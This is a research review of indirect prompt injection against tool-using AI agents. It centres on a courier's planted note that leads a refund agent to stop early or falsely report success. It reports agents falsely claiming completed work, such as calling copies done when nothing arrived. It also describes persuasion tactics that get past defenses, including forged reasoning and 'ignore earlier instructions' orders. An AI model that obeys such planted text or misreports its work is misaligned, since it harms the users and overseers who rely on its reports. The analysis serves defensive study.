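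The fall of 17.5 points is slightly smaller than the attack success rate, so hijacking could have caused all of it. It could also have caused none of it, because an agent can meet both the user's goal and the attacker's in the same run. A four-way table like the one for WebTrap would narrow this down, and Huang and colleagues have the two checks needed to make one.

Many of their agents also started on the attacker's task without finishing it. When the attack was a pop-up, agents clicked on it in 52.4% of runs but met the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. So in at least a third of runs, the agent clicked but the attack still counted as a failure. Those runs may still have gone worse for the user, if the detour used up steps or left the agent on the wrong page.

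The overall attack success rate needs careful reading because it includes attacks written into the user's own instruction, which succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about a third of the time. The attacks placed in web pages are the relevant ones for indirect prompt injection. In any category of these attacks, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on the planted item in at most 5.4% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. Newer models seem much better at ignoring a suspicious button, but this test doesn't measure whether they're also better at ignoring a false statement about their progress.

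### What persuades an agent to leave its task

Korgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. By that measure, 25% of attacks worked, ranging from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1. A click is easy to score, and researchers don't have to decide whether an agent that started the attacker's task but didn't finish it had refused or was incapable. But the measure doesn't cover what the agent did after the click, including whether it returned to the user's task.

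The study is more useful as evidence about persuasion. Each attack combined one of seven principles from the psychology of influence with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. Each principle appeared in 540 runs and each technique in 756, so dividing the published counts by these totals gives success rates.

| Appeal or technique | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Others have already done this (social proof) | 32% |
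| This follows from what you've already agreed to (consistency) | 31% |
| Someone in charge requires it (authority) | 24% |
| We belong to the same group (unity) | 18% |
| Forged reasoning steps | 30% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 15% |

Plain orders worked least often of the five techniques, and forged reasoning worked twice as often as plain orders. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models tend to trust text written in the style of their own reasoning. An attacker could fairly easily adapt an appeal to consistency to the stop decision, for instance by saying that the agent has already confirmed the refund and should now close the case. Korgul and colleagues didn't test that, and all six of their models date from 2025.

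Where the injected text appeared mattered far more than the appeal it made. In one test on a copy of LinkedIn, the user asked the agent to find out where a candidate was allowed to work. With three open models, injected text in an unrelated post succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the same kind of text in the candidate's "About" section, where the agent was looking for the answer, succeeded 52% to 59% of the time. In another test, small changes that made the text mention the user's task raised the average success rate on a calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%.

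Both results suggest that the refund agent is vulnerable, because the courier writes in the order record, which the agent has to read, and any note about a refund is relevant to the agent's task.

### A competition among human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which human attackers wrote the injections, supported by AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are for an earlier generation of models, from 2025.

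A per-attempt attack success rate can make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who can keep trying. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. But unlike a courier, they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

The competition reveals little about false stops, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of the attack.

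One scenario comes close to harm by omission. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message tells it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant only left the email out, the user would suffer nearly the same harm, since they would think nothing urgent had arrived. The attack would presumably still count as failed, because the assistant hadn't taken the specified action.

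### Evaluators that read the attacker's text

Planted text can also end a run by misleading a separate evaluator, such as the one behind Claude Code's goal command, even if the working model would have continued. Benchmarks that use an LLM judge have the same weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues score AgentDojo with ordinary code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a judge.

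The judge in AdvSim2Real is exposed in this way because it reads the same pages as the agent. Hashmi and colleagues measured its accuracy without an attacker by running four versions of the agent in a real browser and comparing the judge's verdicts with an exact check of the submitted form. The judge never rejected a run that passed the check but accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed it, so all its errors overstated the agent's performance.

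No such check exists for the attacked runs, which took place only in the simulation. During training, the attacker earned a reward whenever its notice turned a success verdict into a failure, so a notice that made the judge reject good work would have earned as much as one that made the agent do bad work. The judge could have rejected good work in some of the roughly 370 pairs in which only the agent's last message changed. If so, the agent was less vulnerable than the completion rates suggest.

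This experiment doesn't show how often a web page could convince an evaluator that unfinished work is complete, because the attack was meant to produce the opposite verdict. Doing so might not be difficult, since the judge's errors already leaned toward accepting work when there was no attack.

A mistaken evaluator can produce a wrong score in a benchmark or a false stop inside an agent, and in training it can teach an agent bad habits. Hashmi and colleagues also used their judge to reward the agent. In one training task, the judge approved two runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. The researchers don't know how common such errors were. Frequent rewards for wrong totals give an agent less incentive to check its work before it stops.

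### The missing measure

No public benchmark appears to measure directly how often injected text makes an agent falsely claim success. One reason is how researchers define an attacker's goal. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that searches for attacks on web agents, lists preventing task completion among an attacker's aims. But the goals tested under that heading were deleting a code repository, deleting a user account and dropping a database table, all of which require an action the user never asked for.

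*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful definition of prompt injection to turn ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. The definition depends on who wrote a piece of text and what that person has the authority to say. A job candidate has the authority to describe their own skills in a CV, so even an untruthful description doesn't count as an injection. But a line in the CV saying that the personnel department has approved the candidate does count, because a candidate can't give that approval.

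MetaPI's rule would correctly count the lie in the courier's note as an attack, because the courier may report that a parcel arrived damaged but has no authority to record that the shop has paid a refund. However, the next part of the definition divides attackers' goals into two types, redirecting an action that the task needs, such as by changing the amount of a payment, and adding a new action. A note that makes the agent skip the refund fits neither type.

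*DIBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that have to choose among several options, comes closest to the missing measure. It runs each case with and without the injection, using the same random seed, and separately scores whether the agent makes a choice and whether that choice is acceptable. The difference between the two scores is the share of runs in which the agent finished with an unacceptable choice, and comparing that share with and without the injection shows how much of it the attack caused. But an agent that chooses the wrong product has made a different error from one that claims a purchase it never made. DIBench's attack success rate also counts only cases in which the agent picks the attacker's option.

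A direct measure would combine existing methods: paired runs (as in AdvSim2Real and DIBench), a program that checks the state of the world (as in ANGLER), and a record of what the agent claimed. The score would be the increase in the rate of false success claims. In the invented refund example, that rate rises 6 points, from 10% to 16%, and neither of the usual scores would show the increase.

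## How prompt-injection defenses handle a false stop

The usual tests don't score false stops, so the best way to predict how a defense would handle one is to look at how the defense works, especially what it inspects.

A defense may catch a note in which the courier tells the agent to skip the refund and close the case, but miss one in which the courier only claims that the shop refunded the customer on Monday.

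### Filters and training that target commands

StruQ gives a model two separate inputs, one for the developer's instruction and one for untrusted data. The software puts reserved markers between them and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. Chen, Piet and colleagues train the model on clean examples and examples with a stray instruction in the data, where the correct output always answers the original instruction. On Llama 7B, this cut the success rate of a fake completion that uses the application's own headings from 96% to 0%. However, an attack that uses the model's internals to search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time.

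In about half of the altered training examples, a fake reply comes before the stray instruction, and the model still has to answer the original request. This training might help against a note that imitates a finished conversation. But a new instruction follows each fake reply, so the model may have learned only to ignore the instruction. The courier's claim contains no instruction. A model trained this way is supposed to use the data in its answer, so it would be behaving as intended if it read that the shop had paid and acted on that.

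DataFilter is a small model that rewrites untrusted text before the agent's main model reads it. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained it to remove any task that an attacker had hidden in a passage. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut the success rates of the two strongest attacks from about 42% to 0.2% or less. It reduced utility by about 1% on average across benchmarks.

DataFilter's design assumes that injections "are all commanded by imperative sentences". The courier's command fits that assumption, but the claim does not. The filter also uses the user's request to decide what is relevant, so it would probably keep a claim about a refund when the request is about a refund. When a tool returns structured data, DataFilter cleans each field separately to keep the format valid, so it would process the courier's note without the payment status that contradicts it a few fields away.

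### Where in a run planted commands work

Filtering every tool result takes time, so a developer might want to filter only the riskiest ones. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested where in a run a planted command does the most damage. GPT-4o-mini worked on 20 office tasks, each designed to take three tool calls, and the command appeared in a different tool result each time. The published counts also show how often the agent got far enough to read the command.

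| Tool result containing the command | Runs in which the agent read it | Runs in which it obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 |

Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first result would have covered 12 of the 18 successful attacks. But successes dropped from 12 when the command was in the first result to 4 when it was in the second mostly because some agents finished before reaching it. Among agents that read the command, 67% obeyed when it was in the first result and 57% when it was in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

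In the refund task, the first result is the customer's email and the second is the order record, which contains the courier's note. A shop that followed this advice would clean the email but not the note. A false claim of completion might also do more harm late in a run, when the agent is deciding whether to stop, but Rashidi tested only commands to take an action.

Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the commands, partly because it often answered without calling any tools. In one run, it read a command to change someone's permissions and then replied, "The audit is complete. No immediate action is required." Rashidi counts this as resistance, whether or not the audit was complete, because an attack counts as successful only if the attacker's chosen address, file or role appears in an action.

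### When the defense itself stops the work

Some defenses classify incoming text and reject whatever looks like an injection. He and colleagues compared several of them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One widely available detector cut the average attack success rate from 16.9% to 3.6%, but it also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 42.7% to 15.6%.

This detector would thwart an attacker who wants the customer's list, but it might help a courier who wants to prevent a refund. As with the safety filters described earlier, the courier could write something that the detector is sure to reject, so that the defense withholds the order record.

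### Auditing the agent's actions

AttriGuard, the defense that He and colleagues built, tests whether text from outside caused a tool call. It works as follows.

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The software rewrites everything the tools have returned, turning structured data into ordinary prose and direct address into the third person. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
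3. The agent receives the same history of actions with the rewritten results, and proposes its next call again.
4. If an equivalent call appears, the software executes the original. Otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

On AgentDojo, none of four standard attacks got past this test. An automated attacker that tailored its text to the defense succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against three other defenses.

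However, AttriGuard first checks whether the agent has proposed a tool call. If it hasn't, the software returns the agent's answer without running the comparison. An agent that believes the courier and stops has proposed no call, so AttriGuard has nothing to examine. The AttriGuard paper explicitly excludes attacks that work only through the agent's text.

The theory behind AttriGuard is broader than its procedure. It defines the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ as

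$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the tool results. The second term uses what that probability would be if the results could supply facts but couldn't otherwise steer the agent. A planted command to send out the customer list makes the control effect large and positive for that call. A note that suppresses a refund makes the effect negative for the refund call. If the probability of that call falls from 0.98 to 0.05, the control effect is about −3. AttriGuard wouldn't detect this suppression because it examines only the calls that the agent proposes.

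A developer could close part of the gap by making the same comparison whenever the agent tries to stop. If the agent proposes a refund after reading the rewritten results, the original wording probably made it stop. This should work against the courier's command, but it would probably fail against the claim that the shop refunded the customer on Monday. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the agent would still read that claim, attributed to the text, and might stop in both runs.

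The few attacks that beat AttriGuard suggest this weakness is real. In every case, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a certain website. The automated search could drop the commanding language and leave only a mild hint that the site had more information. The agent still visited the site after the rewriting, since looking for information was a plausible part of the user's task.

AttriGuard also blocked the attacker's tasks better than it protected the user's. With Gemini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 52.3% of user tasks under attack, compared with 67.4% without one. The two percentages weight the tasks differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because another defense in the same comparison did slightly better under attack than without one. Some agents may have stopped early, and others may have lost track of the task after a blocked call.

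### Checking instructions and final answers

Task Shield, from Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, does examine the agent's final message. A language model extracts every instruction from each message, including the agent's own text and the results of its tools. It then scores how much each instruction $e$ contributes to each of the user's tasks $t$, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores:

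$$S(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} s(e,t).$$

If the total is zero, Task Shield flags the instruction, reminds the agent of the user's tasks, and asks it to address any that are incomplete. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%.

The courier's command to skip the refund should score zero because it does not help to make the refund. That score triggers a reminder, which is what an agent needs when it is about to stop too early. But neither the courier's claim nor the agent's report that the customer has her money is an instruction, so the extraction step should return an empty list for both. That leaves nothing to score and triggers no reminder.

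The reminder may be useful in itself. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, removing it reduced the user tasks completed under attack from 53 to 46 out of 105, though each case was run only once, so the difference could be chance. A developer could send the reminder every time the agent tries to finish. This would help an agent that had forgotten a step more than it would help a misled agent, which would look at the list and consider the refund done.

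*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) takes a narrower approach that depends less on a model's judgment, checking where each action is going. Ordinary code allows an email or payment if the user named the recipient or a trusted tool returned it in a field reserved for such information, like a sender's address. An address that appears only in the body of an email doesn't qualify, although fixed rules and a second model can approve some exceptions. In 2,847 attacked runs on AgentDojo, with three models and a standard attack, no agent sent anything to an attacker's chosen target.

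If the agent never issues the refund, the target check has no recipient to examine. SPILLWAY also removes planted recommendations from the agent's final answer, but Lim and colleagues say the target check does not protect against other injected text in an answer. A second component deletes text that matches fixed patterns, including passages that address the agent about its task. It could well catch the courier's command, but probably not a plain statement that the shop has paid.

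With a small model, the target check alone stopped every attack. Adding this text filter still raised the share of user tasks completed under attack, from about 18% to 29% in the chat tasks and from 24% to 34% in the travel tasks. Lim and colleagues explain that after reading an injection, an agent may keep working for the attacker and neglect the user, even if every harmful call fails.

After a false success, these defenses can at least examine the confirmation email. Task Shield should accept the email because the user asked for it, and SPILLWAY should accept it because it goes to the address in the customer's own email. AttriGuard might block it if the agent, given the rewritten results, proposes the refund at that point instead. That again depends on whether the courier's wording or the supposed fact misled the agent.

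### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how an agent determines when its work is finished. One model writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted content enters its context. Software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from, while an isolated model without tools extracts information from untrusted text.

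For the refund, the program might find the order number, look up the price, call the refund tool and email the customer. The run ends when the program finishes. Neither version of the courier's note can delete the call to the refund tool, so as long as the program contains no conditions, this approach is the strongest of these defenses against a false stop.

A careful programmer would probably have the program check whether a colleague has already refunded the customer before paying again. If the isolated model makes that check by reading the order record, the courier's claim determines which branch runs. The plan is still fixed, but it now includes a legitimate way to skip the refund. The developer can avoid this by having the program check with the payment provider instead.

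The isolated model needs a way to signal that a text lacks the information the program needs, or it would have to guess. Planted text could trigger that signal when the information is actually there, for instance by making the order number seem unreliable. The false signal is little help in stealing money, but it may be all an attacker needs to prevent a payment. The program then has to stop, try again or ask the user, and the amount of harm depends on which it does.

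The data-injection results for CaMeL described earlier suggest that the isolated model can also return a false value, such as the wrong order number. A program written in advance may not allow for every failure either. If the bank declines the refund and the program doesn't check for that, it will still send the confirmation.

Fixing the plan in advance makes the agent slower and less able to complete tasks. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but with no attack present it completed only 38.0% of user tasks, compared with 57.6% for the unprotected agent. It also took an average of 165 seconds per task instead of 11. Many requests can't be planned in full before the agent has read anything. CaMeL's completion rate didn't fall under attack, when it was 42.5%, as one would expect if planted text can't easily pull the agent away from its plan. However, those attacks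 tried to add actions, so the tests didn't cover the conditions and missing values that an attacker would exploit to cause a false stop.

### Checking who may make a claim

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) comes closest to dealing with the courier's lie. It studies attackers who control one part of a tool's response and use it to make false claims about the world. In its example, a user wants food from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 writes in its own description tags that the platform rates it 4.9. The agent orders from it, and a guard that reviews the order does not flag it, because the order fits the false rating.

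Before the agent reads a response, PIPES has a model check whether each part is the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For structured data, developers write these expectations for each field in advance. For emails and web pages, the model infers them from what the agent was looking for and who supplied the text.

In the refund task, the developer's expectations for the notes field could include the limit on the courier's authority, which MetaPI's definition also accounts for. The claim about Monday's refund would then fail the first check, even if it were true. If the order record shows that no refund was made, the claim would fail the second check too. PIPES can therefore flag a plain statement, which the other defenses would mostly let through.

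The researchers tested PIPES against an automated attacker that had ten attempts per task and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defense. Averaged over six groups of tasks, PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Average performance without attacks didn't fall. In the three groups adapted from VitaBench, a benchmark of deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, a model that reviewed each proposed action let 29% to 50% of the attacks on Gemma succeed, compared with at most 7.1% for PIPES. This is good evidence that reviewing actions is a weak defense when the attacker has falsified the facts behind them.

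To succeed, each attack on the VitaBench tasks had to produce a specified sequence of unwanted tool calls, such as an order for the wrong quantity. If a false claim made the agent abandon the order, the attack counted as a failure, so the evaluation didn't measure false stops. PIPES should also apply to false stops, because it examines a claim before the agent acts on it, but nobody has tested that.

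Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value may pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict a more trusted source. For example, the courier could write that the customer accepted a replacement kettle at the door. Couriers are authorized to report what happens at the door, so the agent may accept the lie and decide that no refund is due. Only other evidence, such as a message from the customer or the shop's stock records, could expose it.

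Removing suspicious text can also cause a false stop. In the tests, PIPES deleted a whole field entry or message if any part of it broke the rules. If a colleague has recorded in the same notes field which card should receive the refund, the courier's addition could lead PIPES to delete both notes, and the agent might then report that it doesn't know where to send the money. PIPES can also label the text or ask a person, but the researchers tested only deletion. Their figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, so they don't show how often the agent finished the user's work after a deletion.

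Xiao tested the Verify-Before-Abstain prompt against warnings meant to make agents give up, but the effects of the table's defenses on a false stop are inferred from their design.

| Defense | What it inspects | Likely effect on a false stop | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | The boundary between instructions and data | Resists a command to stop, but probably accepts a false claim | Inferred; tests counted only obedience to a planted instruction |
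| DataFilter | The text of tool results, one field at a time | Removes a command to stop, but probably keeps a relevant false claim | Inferred; agent tests counted only unwanted tool calls |
| AttriGuard | Each tool call the agent proposes | None if the agent simply stops; may block a false confirmation email | Inferred; the procedure skips runs that end without a call |
| Task Shield | Tool calls and the instructions in every message, including the final answer | Flags a command and reminds the agent of its task, but passes a false claim or report | Inferred; tests scored the attacker's goal and the user's task |
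| SPILLWAY | The target of each action, and text that matches fixed patterns | May remove a command, but doesn't notice a missing action | Inferred; tests counted actions sent to an attacker's target |
| CaMeL | The flow of data through a program fixed in advance | Protects unconditional steps, but not conditions or values taken from untrusted text | Inferred; tests used attacks that tried to add actions |
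| PIPES | The source and proper subject of each part of a tool's response | Removes claims the writer has no authority to make, but passes lies within that authority | Inferred; the VitaBench tests required specific unwanted calls |

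## Checking completion against the state of the world

A defense can also take away the agent's power to decide that the task is done, even if the agent still believes whatever it reads. Trusted code, which neither the agent nor an outsider can change, inspects the result and allows "done" only if a postcondition holds. The courier may still convince the agent that the shop refunded the customer on Monday, but the run can't end as a success if the payment provider's ledger shows no refund. Advani's telecom runs are slight evidence that this could work, since the simulated customer could also check the system and only 3% of failures were false successes.

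### A postcondition for the refund

Checking only that a refund exists is too weak a test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of a tool that records invoices, which may create a row in a table and then fail before it fills in all the fields. The paper's postcondition therefore requires the row to exist and to contain the right invoice number and amount.

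The refund needs a few more conditions. Let $w'$ be the state of the world when the agent tries to finish, and $R$ the set of refunds that the provider's ledger currently lists as successful against this order's payment. Then

$$\varphi(w') = [\,|R| = 1\,] \wedge [\,a = 40\,] \wedge [\,k = k_0\,] \wedge [\,m = 1\,],$$

where $a$ is the refund's amount in pounds, $k$ the card that received it and $k_0$ the card that the customer paid with. The last term, $m$, is 1 if the shop's mail server has sent a confirmation to the customer's address on file since the refund went through. Each part catches a different mistake.

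| Requirement | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The refund is against this order's payment | The courier's note cites a £40 refund to another customer |
| It is currently successful | The bank declined the refund or later reversed it |
| There is exactly one | The agent paid again after a timeout |
| It is for £40 | The agent refunded £4 |
| It went to the original card | The money went to someone else |
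| The confirmation followed it | The agent told the customer about a refund that hadn't happened |

This postcondition describes the state of the world, not the agent's actions, so it works whether or not the courier is telling the truth. If a colleague did make the refund on Monday, the ledger shows it, and the agent is right not to pay again.

The expected values must also come from a trusted source. If the agent copies the order number from an email and gives it to the check, the check could succeed even though the agent refunded the wrong order. The shop's software should set and lock the order number when the employee opens the case.

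### Checking a single action

Mansoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that can't tell whether an action worked. If a refund tool times out, the provider may have made the payment even though its reply never arrived, so trying again could pay the customer twice.

Their software handles an unclear reply in three steps.

1. It waits briefly, then runs a verifier that can read the state of the world but not change it.
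2. The verifier returns true, false or unknown. It needs the third answer because many databases take time to show a change, so a missing refund may simply not be visible yet.
3. The software accepts the action if the answer is true, repeats it if false, and waits and checks again if unknown.

Each attempt carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeated request and avoid executing it twice.

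Mansoor and colleagues tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator that injected timeouts, delays and partial updates. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, with 25 runs per method, the verifier raised the success rate from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate side effects from 72% to 20%. On a task that involved recording an invoice, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%, but the agent without the verifier already succeeded 96% of the time.

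These figures don't measure false claims of success, and the published algorithm doesn't check for them. It runs the verifier only after an unclear reply, and if the tool reports success, it accepts the report immediately. To protect the stop decision, the verifier also has to run when the tool reports success.

### Checking a whole task

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, put the completion check at the end of the task. Their agents worked with a live data service that stores files at several sites, where a change at one site takes time to reach the others. One task was to copy a file to a named site, and the other was to delete a file from every site.

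Before each run, an operator set the condition to be met, a deadline of 30 seconds and what to do if the condition wasn't met. A separate program read the state of the service every 3 seconds. The agent never saw these readings. The software released the agent's report only if the condition was met by the deadline. Otherwise, it called the agent again with the correct target, or waited and checked again. After three cycles or 120 seconds, it ended the task as unverified.

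Seven models did each task eight times without the gate and eight times with it. Six of the deletion runs with the gate were excluded because the initial copies of the file weren't in place.

| | Copying | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the gate | 56 | 56 |
| Missed the condition | 23 | 16 |
| Missed it, but the agent reported success | 21 | 12 |
| Runs with the gate | 56 | 50 |
| Ended in a verified completion | 56 | 50 |
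| Verified, but contradicted by later readings | 0 | 0 |

In another 56 copying runs with the gate, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so every first attempt missed the deadline. The software eventually verified 53 of the runs and ended the other three as unverified. Later readings didn't contradict any of the 53 either.

The later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so the zeros show that the condition stayed true, not that it captured what the user wanted. For copying, the condition compared only the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass. The gate also gave agents more chances. In the 56 ordinary copying runs, 29 first attempts failed and the software recovered all of them.

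The agents without the gate had usually checked something before making a false claim. In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had read something back from the service. In six cases, it saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In five, it treated an accepted transfer request as proof that the file had arrived, and in four, it read the size of a whole folder instead of the size of the file.

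Better information helped the agents do the task but not judge the result. When the prompt stated the exact target, condition and deadline, the number of missed conditions fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete.

### What waiting until the deadline adds

Orzechowski and colleagues also applied checks that require fewer resources to the records of the runs without the gate. The table shows how many of the missed conditions each check would have accepted as complete.

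| Check | Copying (23 missed) | Deleting (16 missed) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is done | 21 | 12 |
| No failed call or health alarm | 14 | 11 |
| An LLM judge reads the transcript | 0 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reports | 1 | 9 |
| Watching the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero by definition because the other rows are measured against it. The LLM judge looks perfect only because it accepted very little. It failed to confirm 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions.

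A single look at the state did almost as well as waiting for copying, but it accepted nine of the 16 missed deletions. Some of those deletions may have been late. One good reading before the deadline meets the condition, so a look before then shouldn't pass a run that the full check fails. But if the file disappeared after 35 seconds, past the deadline, and the agent reported at 40, a look at 40 seconds would find it gone. A late refund is usually much less serious than a missing one, so for many tasks the table overstates how bad a single look is.

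Waiting also avoids rejecting good work too early. The published counts imply that none of the 56 copying runs had met the condition after 10 seconds, so a check at that point would have rejected every run. The number that had met it rose to 15 after 20 seconds, 33 after 30 and 36 after 40.

### The No False Success theorem

In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) proves under what conditions a gate rules out false success. In this system, a model first turns the user's goal into a plan in which every step has a condition and a test for it that a computer can run. Software then works through the plan and marks the run as done only if every test along the way ran and passed. Otherwise, the run stalls.

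Let $G$ mean that the user's goal holds. The theorem has three assumptions.

- **A1, sound tests:** if the test for step $s$ passes, then $g_s$ is true.
- **A2, enforcement:** the run can reach "done" only through steps whose tests ran and passed.
- **A3, plan coverage:** if all the conditions on the path to "done" are true, then so is $G$.

The proof follows the same order. Suppose a run is marked as done. By A2, every test on its path passed. By A1, every $g_s$ is therefore true, and by A3 the goal holds:

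$$\text{done} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{all tests passed} \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_s g_s \;\Rightarrow\; G.$$

This argument does not depend on the agent's confidence. A test that wrongly fails can only stall the run, not produce a false success.

The proof leaves out time, though. A refund may pass its test at step 3, and the bank may reverse it before step 5. The conclusion holds only if each condition stays true or the software repeats the tests at the end.

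Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion, which has the agent reflect on its mistakes and try again, and StateFlow, which follows a plan without the enforced tests. Each system attempted 70 programming tasks five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs per system.

| System | True claims of success | False claims | False claims, share of all runs | False claims, share of claims |
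|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 0.95% | 11% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 8.10% | 48% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 25.05% | 47% |

The paper's table lists 85 true claims for Goal-Autopilot, but with that figure its outcomes add up to 1,055 runs. The results for each type of task imply 80 true claims.

Most of the drop in false claims came from runs that were rejected before the agent acted. An auditor compares the plan with the wording of the goal and rejects plans that seem to leave something out. It rejected 866 of the 1,050 runs. StateFlow has no such auditor, so the gap between it and Deng's system reflects both the auditor and the enforced tests, though Deng treats the comparison as isolating the effect of the tests.

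The results were worst on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. In 750 runs, Goal-Autopilot fixed none of the bugs and claimed success five times, all of them false. A low rate of false claims across all runs therefore doesn't mean that a user can trust the agent when it claims success.

Deng attributes the remaining false claims to A3. Earlier trials show how a plan can miss the goal. In one, the model dropped the dot from the file name "hello.py", so the tests looked for a different file. In another, the program had to reject a list of dangerous file paths, but the model reduced that list to a single test that was easy to pass.

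### Why ordinary error rates don't limit an attacker

None of these three studies included an attacker, and Orzechowski and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate evasion. Even if the studies' error rates are accurate, they don't measure how a check performs against the courier.

Let $e$ be the evidence that a check reads, and let $V(e) = 1$ if the check passes. Its false pass rate on ordinary failures is

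$$\varepsilon = \sum_{e\,:\,V(e)=1} P(e \mid G = 0).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an average over the evidence that ordinary failures produce, but an attacker can choose the evidence. Any useful check must accept some evidence, $e^{*}$, because it has to pass when the task has succeeded. If the attacker can write $e^{*}$, the check passes every time, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Suppose the shop's gate checks for the word "refunded" in the order notes. If colleagues write it by mistake after one in every 1,000 failed refunds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, but the courier can write it on every order.

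If the attacker can't touch the evidence, then what the check reads depends only on the state of the world, $w'$. The probability of a false success under attack is then at most

$$\max_{w'\,:\,G(w')=0} P(V = 1 \mid w').$$

This is the check's worst case rather than its average, because the attacker can still steer the agent toward the state that the check handles worst. For example, if $\varphi$ didn't specify the card, the courier might persuade the agent to send the £40 to his own card. The maximum is zero only if the criterion covers the whole goal and the evidence is accurate.

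### Three conditions for a sound check

Deng's assumptions therefore have to hold for any text the attacker might plant, which puts three conditions on the design of the check.

1. **The criterion comes from the user or trusted code.** If the agent works out the criterion from what it reads, the courier can write that a refund counts as complete once someone has logged it.
2. **The evidence comes from a channel that the attacker can't write, even through the agent.** A "refund complete" box in the order record fails if the agent can tick it, because a misled agent will tick it for the courier. The payment ledger passes, since the agent can change it only by making a refund. A developer needs to know each record's provenance to apply this condition.
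3. **The agent can't overrule the verdict.** A failed, missing or inconclusive check has to mean "not verified", whatever the agent's final message says.

The first condition protects A3, the second protects A1, and the third protects A2. If any of them fails, the courier can get a false success. If all three hold and the criterion is complete, he can't, though he may still be able to prevent the refund.

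### Stop hooks in coding agents

Some coding agents can already run such a check through hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that the agent's software runs at fixed points. A Stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Stop hook in Claude Code can block the stop and give Claude a reason to continue. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a similar feature in Codex. The table applies the three conditions to these and some related features.

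| Feature | Who sets the criterion | What the check reads | What can end the run without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Stop hook with a script | The script's author | Whatever the script looks up | A failed script, or a cap on repeated blocks |
| Claude Code, Stop hook with a second agent | The hook's author | Files and test results | The same cap |
| Claude Code, goal command | The user | The conversation | A verdict that the goal is impossible |
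| Codex, Stop hook with a script | The script's author | Whatever the script looks up | Another Stop hook that orders a halt |
| Codex, goal command | The user | What Codex has seen | Codex's own confidence that it has finished |

Only the scripts can fully meet the condition about evidence, for example by querying the payment ledger. For Claude Code's goal command, Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate, but planted text can appear in that output. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to name commands or artifacts that prove progress, yet Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". A second agent that inspects files has more direct evidence, but it may also read planted text in those files.

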